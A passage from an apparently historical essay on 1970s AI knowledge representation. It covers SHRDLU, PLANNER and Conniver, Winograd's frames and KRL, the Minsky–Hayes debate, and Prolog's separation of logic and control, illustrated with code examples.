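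These answers come from the way PLANNER breaks down a task. In his 1974 lectures, Winograd showed the goals that are active when the program has to grasp block B1 while it is holding B2:

```
(GRASP B1)
   (GET-RID-OF B2)
      (PUTON B2 TABLE1)
         (PUT B2 (453 201 0))
            (MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

The numbers are coordinates. To explain why it put B2 on the table, the program goes up one line and answers that it was getting rid of B2. If the user asks why again, it goes up another line and answers that it was trying to grasp B1. To answer a "how" question, it goes down and describes the goals it used to achieve the one the user asked about.

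To answer questions about past events, SHRDLU kept a log of its larger goals. Each entry had a start time, an end time and a reason, which was the next recorded goal above it. The theorems made these entries as they ran, so the explanations matched the goals the program had pursued. But the explanations were incomplete, because the log omitted small steps such as individual hand movements and could not record the alternatives the program had considered. A user could learn that SHRDLU had moved a pyramid to clear a cube, but not why it had chosen that cube over another.

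The program was much worse at answering questions about its own abilities. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, SHRDLU said it didn't know, because there was no example in the scene. When the user told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and reported that it couldn't. In his 1973 chapter *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd commented that the system could not examine the details of its programs, even though these ultimately defined what it could do.

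A person could have inspected this knowledge by reading the code and answered the question about pyramids, but SHRDLU could use it only to carry out commands. This supports McCarthy's and Nilsson's case for declarative knowledge, since the sentence "nothing can stand on a pyramid" could have served for both planning and conversation. Winograd thought that programs might one day treat PLANNER theorems as data and modify them. SHRDLU could already create simple theorems from English sentences, but that is easier than working out what an existing theorem will do.

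### How far the success went

Winograd had made the blocks world very simple. Objects could not rotate, and the robot had one hand with only three elementary actions: moving, grasping and letting go. An object counted as supported by whatever was directly beneath its centre of gravity. He pointed out that by this rule a simple bridge has no support, because nothing is under its middle. As with Green's axioms, a reader could easily find the false assumption, and the program worked because the assumption never caused an error in its small world.

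In the 1974 lectures he listed further limits. SHRDLU did not handle hypothetical statements, accepted only a limited range of new facts, and could not discuss acts of speech. It also had almost no model of why someone was talking to it. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." The listener may first think that the bottle broke. But if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, the table probably broke, since tools are useful for repairing a table but not a Coke bottle. SHRDLU couldn't make inferences like this about a speaker's purpose.

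The demonstration was also less representative than it looked. In a 1991 oral-history interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the famous dialogue carefully, line by line. Someone who typed a different question had some chance of getting an answer if it was close to one in the dialogue, but nobody had tried to make the program usable by other people.

The published dialogue therefore shows that SHRDLU could combine language, planning and memory in ways that earlier programs had not, but it does not show how often SHRDLU would have succeeded with an ordinary user. It also cannot be compared directly with QA3's results, because Green tested QA3 on questions from other people's programs, while Winograd chose both the subject and the conversation. Winograd also wrote procedures specifically for that subject, so it is hard to separate the advantages of PLANNER from those of working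 in a very small world.

### Conniver and the argument about backtracking

By 1972, Sussman, who had helped implement Micro-Planner, and Drew McDermott, also at MIT, had turned against PLANNER's automatic backtracking. In *Why Conniving Is Better Than Planning* (1972), they argued that programs that relied on it often used the worst available algorithm for a problem. It was so easy to set a goal and let the language search that programmers didn't analyse the problem properly. A single THGOAL could start a long loop of trial and failure, even though nothing in the code looked like a loop.

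Suppose a robot chooses a place to put down a box, makes three other choices with ten options each, and then discovers that the box is blocking the door. PLANNER returns to the most recent choice, which has nothing to do with the box. It may go through all 1,000 combinations of the three later choices before it tries another place for the box. A person would move the box at once, because they know it caused the problem. Ordinary backtracking doesn't use that information. It also undoes the work done since the last choice, including results that would still be useful.

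Sussman and McDermott's alternative was a language called Conniver. It kept PLANNER's data base and still called procedures by pattern, but it did not backtrack automatically. When several facts or methods matched a pattern, Conniver produced a list of possibilities, and the programmer specified when to try the next one and when to stop. A program could also explore a hypothetical situation in a separate context and keep what it found there. Programmers could therefore respond to the cause of a failure, but they had to work out the response themselves.

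Their criticism is partly about inspection. A reader of a PLANNER theorem can see which goals it sets, but not which earlier decisions the program will revise if a goal fails. Conniver put more of the choices about what to revise in the code, where a reader could see them. But this also meant more code to read, and the result was further from a collection of rules that a person could check one at a time.

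Hewitt had already responded to similar complaints. He submitted his thesis in January 1971, more than a year before Sussman and McDermott's paper, and included a section called "Myths about PLANNER". Hewitt listed four myths:

- Consequent theorems are useful only for working backwards from a goal.
- PLANNER does only depth-first search.
- The use of failure implies inefficient search.
- PLANNER does only what it is told to do.

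Other features of his design help explain why he rejected these claims. The full language allowed several processes to work on a problem at once, so a program did not have to follow a single line of search to its end. Recommendations could also rule out poor options before the program tried them, which reduced backtracking. If a programmer used these features well, a failed attempt need not take much computation.

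That defence has some force against the claim that PLANNER was inefficient by nature, but less against Sussman and McDermott's point about what the language encouraged. The version Winograd described searched depth-first by default, and a programmer had to do extra work to get anything better. Hewitt's rejection of the last myth also has an awkward consequence for inspection. PLANNER could do things that nobody had explicitly told it to do because it could choose procedures by pattern, including procedures added later. This made the language flexible, but to predict what a program would do, a person had to know every theorem that might match, as well as the one that set the goal.

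## Winograd's frames and KRL: an attempt to combine the two

By the end of 1974, Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, reported that Winograd had begun a new system on entirely different principles, although nobody had shown that SHRDLU was fundamentally wrong. Wilks attributed the change partly to fashion in AI, but he also had his own objection to SHRDLU. The program defined "pick up" as a procedure for grasping an object and raising the hand, which would not help it understand a sentence about someone who picks up their bags and runs for a train. Wilks concluded that the code gave one use of the words and not their sense.

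Winograd explained his new direction in lectures in Tokyo in March 1974. He now treated logic (general but slow) and ordinary programs (fast but rigid) as opposite extremes, and he wanted a notation with the advantages of both.

### Four operations

To compare notations that look nothing alike, Winograd asked how a system using each of them would carry out four operations:

- Control: deciding what to do next.
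- Retrieval: finding knowledge that might be worth trying.
- Matching: working out whether a piece of knowledge applies to the problem, and how.
- Application: drawing a conclusion or taking an action.

Suppose someone asks whether anyone owns Fido, and the system has stored the facts that Fido is a dog and that every dog has an owner. Retrieval picks out the rule about owners, matching connects "every dog" with Fido, and application gives the conclusion that Fido has an owner. Control determines whether the system tries this rule before other methods, such as searching through everyone's possessions.

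The table compares three notations on these operations and on three of the qualities Winograd wanted. Naturalness is his term for how easily a person can express new knowledge in a notation. Predicate calculus is the logic QA3 used.

| | Predicate calculus | Ordinary programs | PLANNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One uniform proof procedure | The programmer fixes it in advance | The programmer's recommendations, or else depth-first search |
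| Retrieval | Any fact that fits logically | None, since the code names each subroutine | An index of patterns |
| Matching | Unification | Giving values to a subroutine's variables | Comparing a goal with the patterns of theorems |
| Application | Deduce a new fact | Run the subroutine | Run the theorem's steps |
| Efficiency | Low with many facts | Highest | Like a program's, if recommendations are specific |
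| Modularity | High | Often poor | High, if recommendations are not specific |
| Naturalness | A matter of taste | Low for most subjects | Suits both simple rules and sequences of actions |

Winograd did not rate PLANNER's modularity in the lecture, so the entry here is based on the sturdiness test example, in which specific recommendations kept a program from using a new theorem.

None of the three notations has a good way to judge which facts are likely to be relevant. Winograd thought semantic networks came closest. In these, each concept is a node, and links connect it to related concepts. If a sentence mentions Fido and meat, the program can search outwards from both nodes until the searches meet, perhaps at a link from "dog" to "eats meat". But if every node has 20 links, up to 8,000 three-link paths start from each one, and most will be irrelevant to the sentence. These networks also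 had trouble distinguishing "every dog has an owner" from "every person owns a dog".

### Independent pieces and interactions

Winograd's 1975 essay "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy" centres on how pieces of knowledge interact. He pointed out that if facts were completely independent, a system could learn just by accumulating them, but in any realistic system the designer also has to consider how a new piece of knowledge interacts with those already there. People who favour statements assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces and deal with interactions as they arise, while those who favour procedures begin with the interactions and give up some independence to get them. Winograd borrowed Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, whose parts work mostly on their own but still affect one another, and suggested that a good notation should allow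 for both independence and interaction.

An example from his fourth lecture shows why this is difficult. Someone asks Winograd what day of the week April 17 is. He remembers that March 21 was a Thursday, so March 28 was too. A week later would be March 35, which is April 4 because March has 31 days. April 4, 11 and 18 are therefore Thursdays, and April 17 is a Wednesday. Winograd then imagines a calendar in which February has 31 days and March has 29, and says he could use the same procedure after changing the appropriate facts.

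He could easily change too few facts. If he changes only the length of March, the "35th" becomes April 6, and he gets Monday for April 17. But February's three extra days also move March 21 from Thursday to Sunday, if the year still begins on the same weekday. Counting from Sunday gives Thursday, the right answer. The weekday of March 21 looks like an independent fact, and a person can check it against a calendar without thinking about February. A system that lets users change the length of February still has to represent how that length affects the weekday of March 21.

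### What a frame contains

A frame is a collection of facts and procedures about one concept. Winograd was developing a notation for frames with Daniel Bobrow at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, and illustrated it with two simplified examples:

```
GIVE  isa ACT
   ACTOR: person
   BENEFICIARY: person
   OBJECT: physical object

PAY  isa GIVE
   OBJECT: money
   REASON: debt
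```

Here "isa" means "is a kind of". A frame inherits whatever the frames above it contain, except where it has an entry of its own. PAY doesn't need to specify that the payer and the recipient are people, because GIVE already does. PAY also inherits a time and a place if every act has them.

Winograd called the lines in capitals the important elements of the concept. A person knows many things about paying, and a program should consider these first because they are the most likely to matter. The choice of lines is therefore a mild form of control knowledge.

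Anyone can read these frames, and most of the lines are easy to check. For example, a reader can see that it is a mistake to require the recipient to be a person, because a tenant may pay rent to a company. PAY inherits this requirement from GIVE, so someone checking PAY also has to read the frames above it. That is still easier than searching for the relevant axiom in a long unordered list, because the reader can follow the "isa" link.

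Exceptions make item checking harder. Winograd wanted a frame to be able to cancel something it would otherwise inherit. A person may normally go to work on Thursdays, for example, but stay at home on one that is a holiday. To find out which Thursdays the line about going to work covers, a reader therefore has to search for exceptions in the frames below it. A date can also inherit from two frames at once. March 21, 1974 was both a Thursday and a holiday, and Winograd acknowledged that it was difficult to know which description a program should use for a given purpose.

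### Procedures that take precedence

The facts in a frame don't specify how to use them, so Winograd proposed attaching procedures to a frame or to one of its lines. Suppose a program has to decide whether an act was a payment. A general procedure would go through the important elements of the PAY frame, checking that there is a payer, a recipient, some money and a debt. A programmer who knew a quicker test could attach it to the frame, and the program would use it instead of the general procedure.

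A frame can mislead a reader when the program relies on an attached test that ignores part of the frame. Suppose the program reads short news stories, in which money nearly always changes hands to settle a debt, and the programmer attaches a test that checks only for money. The test is fast and usually right, but when a grandmother gives a child ten dollars for his birthday, the program classifies the gift as a payment because it never checks for a debt. A person who inspected the frame would correctly read that a payment requires a debt, and would wrongly predict that the program would not classify the gift as one.

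Fikes and Kehler (1985), in *The Role of Frame-Based Representation in Reasoning*, identified the same gap in frame systems generally. These systems offered no direct way to describe declaratively how a program should use the knowledge in its frames. Designers traditionally attached procedures written in the underlying programming language, such as LISP, instead. In KEE, a commercial frame system, a designer could attach a procedure that ran whenever a program looked up or stored a particular value, so a reader could not assume that even looking up a value was a simple operation.

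KEE's frames also contained conditions that a person could read and that any new value had to meet before the system accepted it. In one example from Fikes and Kehler, a truck must have at least 16 wheels, and its owner must be a man who is a doctor or a lawyer and is not Fred. For knowledge about behaviour, they recommended combining frames with if-then rules, which experts found easier to understand than LISP. They reported a great deal of success with this combination, although both worked for IntelliCorp, which sold KEE.

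Another reason Winograd kept facts and procedures together was to avoid brittleness, where a system fails completely because its only method doesn't work. To find the weekday of June 14, a program could check a calendar. If it had no calendar, it could count from a stored date, and if that failed, it could use more general procedures for lists or numbers. At the top of the hierarchy there might be something like a theorem prover, which has no special methods for dates but can combine any facts. The program would be fast on familiar problems and might still solve unfamiliar ones.

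But this arrangement protects only against failures the program can detect. If the program uses the 1973 calendar by mistake, it will answer that June 14, 1974 is a Thursday, when it is a Friday. Because the lookup returned an answer, the program never uses the facts that would have given the right one.

One possible remedy is for the program to derive its quick procedures from the facts. Sussman's program HACKER, which Winograd discussed in the same lecture, did something like this in the blocks world. When its method for putting one block on another failed because something was in the way, HACKER used its factual knowledge about obstacles to write a procedure that removed them first. A person could then check the procedure against the facts behind it, which they could not do with the shortcut for payments. They would need to check it again if the facts changed.

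### Minsky's case against small facts

Marvin Minsky, who was developing frames for computer vision at MIT, criticized logic more generally. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he argued that most theories in AI and psychology were too "minute, local, and unstructured" to explain common sense. He objected to representing knowledge as a collection of separate, simple fragments, and thought the pieces should be larger and their factual and procedural contents more closely connected.

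For Minsky, a frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. It includes information about how to use the frame, what to expect next and what to do if the expectation turns out to be wrong. His frame for the view of a cube has a place for each face, and the entry for one face might include these notes:

- It should be a cube face.
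- It should be visible; if it isn't, consider moving to the right.
- If no suitable face can be found, consider the frame for a box lying on its side.

The first note is a statement about cubes, and the other two are advice about looking at them. A person can read all three, but to judge the advice about the box, they would need to know which other frames the program has and how often it confuses cubes with boxes.

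Minsky's frames also contain defaults, which are assumptions that a program makes until it is told otherwise. If someone mentions a child's birthday party, the program might assume that there was a cake. If it is then told that there was only ice cream, it drops that assumption. In ordinary logic, if a set of statements implies that there was a cake, adding the statement that there was none produces a contradiction, and the old conclusion still follows. Minsky criticized logic for this inability to withdraw conclusions, and he did not think an intelligent system needed to be consistent. He also argued that logic is poorly suited to representing approximate solutions, which people depend on while they work towards better ones.

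These objections are strongest against a program that has only a list of axioms and a uniform proof procedure. QA3, for example, could not make a provisional assumption and later withdraw it. But Minsky had no working system to offer as an alternative. He apologised for often proposing structures without specifying the processes that would use them, and he wrote as though it were obvious how to attach notes to a frame, though he admitted it was not.

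### Hayes's reply

Patrick Hayes, a defender of logic in AI, answered in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of a frame is logic in a new notation. It is easy to see this with Winograd's example. The PAY frame becomes:

- For every x, if x is a payment, then x is an act of giving, the object of x is money, and the reason for x is a debt.

A similar sentence covers GIVE. Inheritance is then an ordinary deduction that requires no new theory of meaning. If an act is a payment, it is an act of giving, so it has a person as its beneficiary.

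The translation also shows that the frame is ambiguous. The sentence above lets a program conclude that a payment involves money and a debt. To recognise a payment, the program also needs the converse, that any act of giving with those properties is a payment. The frame looks the same whether its designer intended only the first statement or both. In logic, the designer has to write the converse down, so a reader can check it.

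Hayes accepted that frames might be useful for organising what a system retrieves. Keeping the facts about payment together can save a program a long search, even if it leaves their meaning unchanged. Fikes and Kehler described KEE similarly. They separated the meaning of a link between frames from the inferences the system makes when someone creates the link. A link might mean, for example, that a particular truck belongs to the class of trucks. Because these built-in inferences are limited in scope, they are much faster than a general theorem prover. This supports Hayes on what frames mean and gives Minsky some support on the value of larger structures for speed.

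Defaults are harder to translate. "There was a cake" is too strong, because the program must be able to withdraw it. The rule is closer to "assume there was a cake unless something known suggests otherwise", and whether it applies depends on everything else in the program's knowledge base. Hayes thought logic could handle such rules by letting a system reason about its own state of knowledge. That would give the default a precise meaning, but a person still couldn't tell from that one rule what the program will assume about a party.

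Minsky's advice about moving to the right is a different case, because it isn't a fact about cubes, whatever notation is used. Hayes regarded computation as controlled deduction, so he could treat the advice as part of the control. His argument therefore works well for the factual part of a frame but leaves open how to represent the rest.

### KRL

Bobrow and Winograd tried to turn these ideas into a programming language called KRL. *An overview of KRL, a Knowledge Representation Language* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1976) describes an ambitious plan. A program could work forwards from new data and backwards from its goals at the same time, with several processes waiting on an agenda in order of priority. Users would supply explicit strategies to decide which process ran next and how much of the computer's resources it could use. They could also supply their own procedures for basic operations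 such as comparing and retrieving descriptions.

This gave control knowledge a definite place but didn't make all of it declarative. Bobrow and Winograd left for later the work of integrating procedure definitions with the notation for descriptions. In the meantime, KRL kept the division that made the payment example misleading, with facts in a readable notation and much of the behaviour in attached code.

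*Experience with KRL-0* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1977) describes one cycle of designing, implementing and testing KRL-0, the first working version of the language, which was tried out in a series of experiments. Bobrow and Winograd deliberately wrote more about their difficulties and disappointments than about their successes. One lasting criticism was that the matcher, the part of KRL that compared descriptions, was sophisticated but slow. This was a serious problem in a language meant to combine the generality of logic with the speed of programs.

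Winograd had wanted matching to be more flexible than unification. He took the idea partly from Merlin, a system that Allen Newell was developing at Carnegie Mellon. In Winograd's example, Merlin can view a pig as a man if it can view a sty as a house and a snout as a nose. This may then lead to working out how a sty resembles a house, and so on. In unification two formulas either fit or don't, but an analogy can be better or worse, so the program needs a way to determine how far to pursue it and when it is good enough.

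Winograd gave his own explanation for the outcome in a 1991 oral-history interview, quoted in the encyclopedia article *KRL (programming language)*. He and Bobrow had wanted a language that was pleasant for engineers to read and write, that processed knowledge like human memory, and whose meaning was as firmly grounded as that of logic. The project, he said, "bogged down under the weight of trying to satisfy all those things at once".

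These aims could conflict. If the user's strategy gives KRL only a short time to compare two descriptions, it may miss a match that it would have found with more time. That is a reasonable way to imitate memory, since people also miss connections when they are in a hurry. But it means that the answer depends on the schedule as well as the descriptions, whereas in logic a conclusion either follows from the facts or doesn't. Someone who understood every description in the system would still need to study the agenda to predict its answers.

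KRL's difficulties don't prove that facts and procedures cannot work well together. The language had several other aims, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with PLANNER or a theorem prover on the same problems. KEE and similar systems later combined frames with rules in more modest designs. But KRL did not provide the working example Winograd had hoped for, a system as easy to inspect as a set of facts and as fast as a program.

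### Description in place of instruction

In "Beyond Programming Languages" (1979), Winograd argued more broadly that as systems grew larger, programmers could no longer understand and maintain them through detailed instructions alone. He called for a shift from specifying algorithms to describing the properties of the objects and components that make up a system.

Winograd had already given a good example in his Tokyo lectures, where he printed part of a program for writing the heading of a daily schedule. The program received dates as six digits, such as 032274 for March 22, 1974. It divided the number by 10,000 to get the month, 3, and then divided the remainder by 100 to get the day, 22, which left 74 for the year. No instruction specifies that dates come in the order month, day, year, so a reader has to work it out from the arithmetic. If a date arrives with the year first, as 740322,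 the program treats 74 as the month.

Winograd's frame for a day makes the order of the six digits in a date explicit. They form three two-digit numbers, with the year first and the month second. Another entry forms the full year by putting "19" in front of the two-digit year, so a reader can see that it will be wrong from 2000 onwards. The program had a comment warning that its calendar function would be invalid after 2001, but only people could use that comment. Winograd wanted such information in a form that the machine could also use to write the program, correct it and explain how it worked.

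Winograd's frame for "every Tuesday next April" contains an error. It gives the year as 1975, the month as April, the weekday as Tuesday, and the possible dates as 2, 9, 16, 23 and 30. Those dates were Tuesdays in 1974 but Wednesdays in 1975. A reader with a calendar can find the error because the frame includes both the year and the weekday. It would be much harder to find if the five numbers appeared alone in a program.

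## Prolog: the same rules with control kept apart

Winograd had argued that a problem solver needs control knowledge and that it fits most naturally inside the rules. Researchers who favoured logic agreed that control knowledge was needed but wanted it kept outside the rules. Hayes, in "Computation and Deduction" (1973), argued that running a program is a form of controlled deduction, and that programmers should write the facts in one language and the control in another. Robert Kowalski, in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979), expressed this as an equation. The logic is the knowledge a program can use to solve a problem, and the control is its strategy for using that knowledge. If the two are separate, a person can check the logic without studying the control, and a programmer can change the control to make the program faster without changing its answers.

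One of Kowalski's examples is the Fibonacci sequence, in which the first two numbers are 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program can use this definition backwards or forwards and get the same answer, with only the control differing. Working backwards from the goal, it finds number 30 (counting from 0) by finding numbers 29 and 28, but to find number 29 it has to find number 28 again. This repetition compounds, and the program makes about 2.7 million calls in all. Working forwards from the two 1s, it needs 29 additions.

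### A rule with two readings

Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel designed the programming language Prolog in Marseille in 1972, after discussions with Kowalski. Its rules are Horn clauses, which have at most one conclusion. Here is the fallible Greek again:

```
human(turing).
human(socrates).
greek(socrates).

fallible(X) :- human(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and X is a variable because it starts with a capital letter. The last line states that anyone who is human is fallible. Prolog also uses it as a procedure, showing that someone is fallible by showing that they are human. The language supplies this procedure, so the programmer has to write only the fact. PLANNER had a rule that worked the same way, but its programmer wrote the procedure, and a reader had to work out the fact behind it.

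Kowalski (1974), in *Logic for Problem Solving*, took the example from the literature on PLANNER, where it served to explain how programs behave. He used it instead to show that people can understand a logic program without knowing what happens inside the machine. To follow what happens there, they also need to know that Prolog tries rules from top to bottom and the conditions of each rule from left to right. If a condition fails, Prolog backtracks as PLANNER did, so it finds the fallible Greek even though it tries Turing first.

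Because the rule is a statement, a program can often use it in ways the rule's author didn't have in mind. Unlike an ordinary procedure for joining lists, Kowalski's rule for appending one list to another can also split a list into two parts, because it describes a relation between three lists without specifying which ones the user already knows.

Statements are not always easier to read, though. Kowalski admitted that the definition of a subset becomes hard to recognise when translated into clauses. (These are not Horn clauses, because one has two alternative conclusions.) He found the clauses easier to understand as a procedure: to show that x is a subset of y, take an arbitrary member of x and show that it belongs to y.

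### Two versions of a path rule

Suppose a program has two one-way roads and a pair of rules for finding a route:

```
road(home, station).
road(station, airport).

path(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- road(X, Z), path(Z, Y).
```

There is a path from X to Y if a road connects them directly, or if a road leads from X to some place Z and there is a path from Z to Y. When a user asks for a path from home to the airport, Prolog finds no direct road and moves on to the last line, where the condition road(home, Z) gives Z the value "station". The remaining goal is a path from the station to the airport, which a direct road provides, so Prolog answers yes.

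Another programmer might write the same rules in a different order:

```
path(X, Y) :- path(Z, Y), road(X, Z).
path(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
```

In logic, it makes no difference which rule comes first or which side of an "and" a condition is on. But in Prolog this version never finds the route:

1. The goal path(home, airport) matches the top rule, so Prolog first tries to find a path from some place Z to the airport.
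2. That goal matches the top rule too, so Prolog tries to find a path to the airport from some other place.
3. The new goal matches the top rule again, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

Prolog never looks at a single road. A complete proof procedure would find the route with either version.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss in testing. If the programmer keeps the rule about direct roads at the top and reverses only the conditions of the longer rule, Prolog still finds the route to the airport. But if someone asks for a path from the airport to home, which doesn't exist, the program searches for ever instead of answering no.

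The original version also has a weakness. Suppose no roads lead to the harbour. When asked for a path from home to the harbour, the program tries every road and correctly answers no. But if someone adds the true fact that the first road is two-way, road(station, home), the same query makes the program loop between home and the station forever.

Every rule and fact in these programs can be read and checked individually. The order of the rules interferes only with predicting behaviour, but it makes that much harder, because a person has to know the order of the text, the whole road map and the question to tell whether an answer will come.

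### The cut

Prolog also has an explicit control instruction, the cut, written as an exclamation mark. Once Prolog passes a cut, it commits itself to the current rule and to the choices it made in reaching that point, so it will not try any later rules for the same goal. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Procedural Control*, a set of lecture slides, illustrate it with the number of parents people have. Two is right for everyone except Adam and Eve:

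```
parents(adam, 0) :- !.
parents(eve, 0) :- !.
parents(X, 2).
```

If someone asks how many parents Adam has, Prolog matches the top line, passes the cut and answers 0. Without the cut, it could then also answer 2.

The last line means that everyone has two parents, which is false. A person checking that line alone should reject it, and would have to study the lines above to see why the programmer left it in. So the cut damages item checking. It also damages readability, because the exclamation mark doesn't correspond to anything about Adam. The program also has an error that is hard to predict from the text. If someone asks whether Adam has two parents, the question doesn't match the top line, which contains a 0, so Prolog never reaches the cut, moves down to the last line and answers yes.

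Other cuts are harmless. Brachman and Levesque describe a program that has to show that Jane is an ancestor of Billy and is male. It proves that she is an ancestor, fails to show that she is male, and then searches for another proof that she is an ancestor, which cannot help. A cut between the two conditions prevents this search without changing any answers. But the symbol is the same in both programs, so a reader has to work out each time whether a cut affects only speed.

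Kowalski had proposed a safer method, in which a programmer could tell the system that a relation gives only one value of y for each x, so that the system could avoid searching for a second. This statement is about the subject, and a person can check it. If it is true and the system works properly, adding it cannot change the program's meaning.

### Negation as failure

A Horn clause cannot have a negative conclusion, so a Prolog program can never prove that something is false. Instead, "not" succeeds when the program fails to prove the statement that follows it, a rule called negation as failure. This works well when the program's records are complete, as a railway timetable should be, but with incomplete records the program can draw false conclusions, as PLANNER did with its list of nations that had never fought a war.

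A rule for finding dead ends shows a further problem:

```
dead_end(X) :- place(X), not(road(X, Y)).
```

It reads naturally: X is a dead end if X is a place and no road leads out of it. Suppose the program has the two original one-way roads and a list of the three places on them. Asked for a dead end, it goes through the places and correctly finds the airport. Now reverse the conditions:

```
dead_end(X) :- not(road(X, Y)), place(X).
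```

When Prolog reaches "not", X has no value yet, so Prolog checks whether there is any road at all. There is, so the condition fails and Prolog answers that there are no dead ends. Changing the order has changed the answer, which the separation of logic and control was supposed to prevent. Brachman and Levesque warn that new variables inside a negated goal cause complications of this sort.

Negation as failure leaves a rule looking readable, but "not" no longer has its ordinary meaning. It does more harm to item checking, because a person cannot judge whether the rule is safe without knowing what else is in the program and whether the records are complete. It also makes behaviour harder to predict because, as with Minsky's defaults, a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. For example, if someone adds a road out of the airport, the program no longer concludes that the airport is a dead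 end.

### How much can control do?

Prolog is a poor test of the idea that programmers should keep logic and control separate, because its control is fixed and a programmer who wants a faster program has to rewrite the logic. Hayes had wanted to leave the logic alone and vary the control, as Kowalski (1988) explained in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*. Kowalski at first resisted Prolog's design because he disliked its incomplete search, and he came to appreciate it only around 1976. By then he saw it as a delicate balance between a fairly primitive theorem prover and a very high-level programming language.

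Kowalski also had reasons to doubt that control alone could make a clear definition efficient. His 1979 paper gave a definition of sorting that is easy to check: y is a sorted version of x if y contains the same items and is in order. The simplest way to use it is to generate the possible orders and test each one, but a list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders. A better strategy tests each partial order as it grows, but Kowalski knew of no strategy that made this definition efficient enough for practical sorting. Quicksort is efficient even with simple control. It splits the list into smaller and larger items, sorts each part and joins the results. Kowalski's rule for quicksort has eight conditions, and a person has to work out how they fit together to see that it sorts a list.

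Kowalski found a similar trade-off in planning. A programmer can write rules about which states are reachable from a fixed starting point, or about which states are reachable from which others. Kowalski considered the first form easier to understand but harder to run efficiently. David Warren's planning program used the second form and ran well in Prolog. Here too, the programmer kept the knowledge in statements but gave up some ease of inspection for speed.

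Databases are the best evidence for keeping control separate. Suppose a company has tables of its suppliers, its parts, and who supplies what. The best place to start is the parts table when looking for who supplies pens, and the suppliers table when looking for what Jones supplies. In the relational databases Kowalski described, users specify only what they want to know, and the system chooses the order. He reported that by 1979 people who worked on databases generally accepted this division. Control is an easier problem in databases than in Prolog, because a search through finite tables always ends, whatever the order.

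### What Prolog took from PLANNER

Kowalski and Hewitt have disagreed for decades about whether Prolog was a new idea. Neither is a neutral witness, but they agree on a good deal. Both note that PLANNER could use the fact that all humans are fallible in two more ways besides the pair Winograd described:

- When told that someone is not fallible, record that they are not human.
- To show that someone is not human, show that they are not fallible.

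Prolog keeps only one of these four procedures, the one that shows someone is fallible by showing that they are human. Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, concludes that Prolog was basically a subset of PLANNER, apart from its use of unification. He also quotes a recollection in which Kowalski acknowledges that trying to rebuild Winograd's system in resolution logic, partly with Colmerauer, led him to read Horn clauses as procedures.

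Kowalski thinks Prolog's main discovery was that Horn clauses are enough for a general-purpose programming language, and that critics who called Prolog a reinvention of PLANNER missed this. PLANNER relied on LISP for much of its ordinary computing. Colmerauer once remarked that nobody would try to define how to join two lists in PLANNER without using LISP, whereas in Prolog the definition takes two clauses.

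In 1970, researchers from MIT came to a workshop in Edinburgh, then a centre of work on resolution, to attack the approach. Maarten van Emden, whose memoir Hewitt quotes, recalled that Seymour Papert sent telegrams saying one day that he would come to speak on "The Irrelevance of Resolution" and the next that he would not. Sussman, still a student, gave the talk in his place, and Papert then arrived by taxi in time to give it again. Van Emden thought the attack hurt because the resolution researchers sensed that the visitors had a point.

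Hayes then learned about PLANNER on a visit to Stanford. He returned to Edinburgh wanting to rewrite the half-finished book on theorem proving that he was writing with Kowalski, and they eventually abandoned it. When Kowalski wrote from Marseille in 1972 about programming in logic, Hayes objected that Kowalski seemed to be taking credit for the idea of controlled deduction. Kowalski later agreed that Hayes had argued for the idea earlier and received little credit. According to Hewitt, Hayes wrote "Computation and Deduction" partly to put on record that he had the idea first.

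Hewitt's deeper claim is that PLANNER's approach, which he calls procedural embedding, is more general than logic programming. Kowalski had written that the discovery he valued most was "that computation could be subsumed by deduction". Hewitt's counterexample to this is a counter that keeps adding 1 until a stop message arrives. The message is certain to arrive, but there is no limit on how long it may take, so the counter always stops but can reach any whole number.

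Hewitt argues that no logic program can do the same. At each step, such a program has finitely many choices. If every sequence of choices ends, then by König's lemma there are only finitely many sequences, and so finitely many possible results. A program that could produce any whole number would therefore also have a sequence that never ends.

The argument assumes that messages are guaranteed to arrive but with no limit on the delay, which is a reasonable description of some networks. It counts against Kowalski's broadest claim but has less bearing on inspection, where Prolog's narrowness is partly an advantage. If a Prolog program contains only Horn clauses, with no cuts or negation, and uses full unification, any answer it gives follows from its statements, a guarantee PLANNER did not offer. Hewitt notes that Prolog systems often switch off part of unification to save time, at the risk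 of incorrect results.

### Was logic to blame?

Hayes widened the defence in "In Defence of Logic" (1977), arguing that any notation for knowledge needs an account of what its expressions mean, and that logic provides one. Robert Moore agreed in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). If a structure in a frame or a network represents the belief that John hit Mary, it is true if John hit Mary and false if he didn't, whatever the notation. Item checking requires some such connection to the world.

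Moore then blamed the poor performance of the 1960s theorem provers on two mistakes. Researchers had imposed one strategy on every axiom, and they had chosen axioms for brevity without considering how a program would use them. He thought MIT's earliest criticism, that the provers lacked control knowledge, was largely justified, but that critics had been wrong to go on to reject logic altogether.

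His example of the mistake about strategy is the rule that a person is Jewish if their mother is. To find out whether Ruth is Jewish, a program that works backwards checks her mother, then her grandmother, and so on forever. If it works forwards from the fact that Ruth's grandmother is Jewish, it reaches Ruth in two steps. The best direction depends on the rule, since other rules work better backwards.

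Moore illustrated the choice of axioms with three definitions of one block being above another. They are equivalent for any finite pile, but one suits a search upwards from the lower block, another suits a search downwards from the upper block, and the third is hard to control for any purpose. Kowalski's history also describes a fault in an early form of resolution itself. Given a rule with several conditions, it tried to solve them in every possible order, which means 40,320 orders for eight conditions. Later methods removed this redundancy, and Kowalski believed that most of Green's examples would have gone much better with those methods, though he didn't report rerunning the examples.

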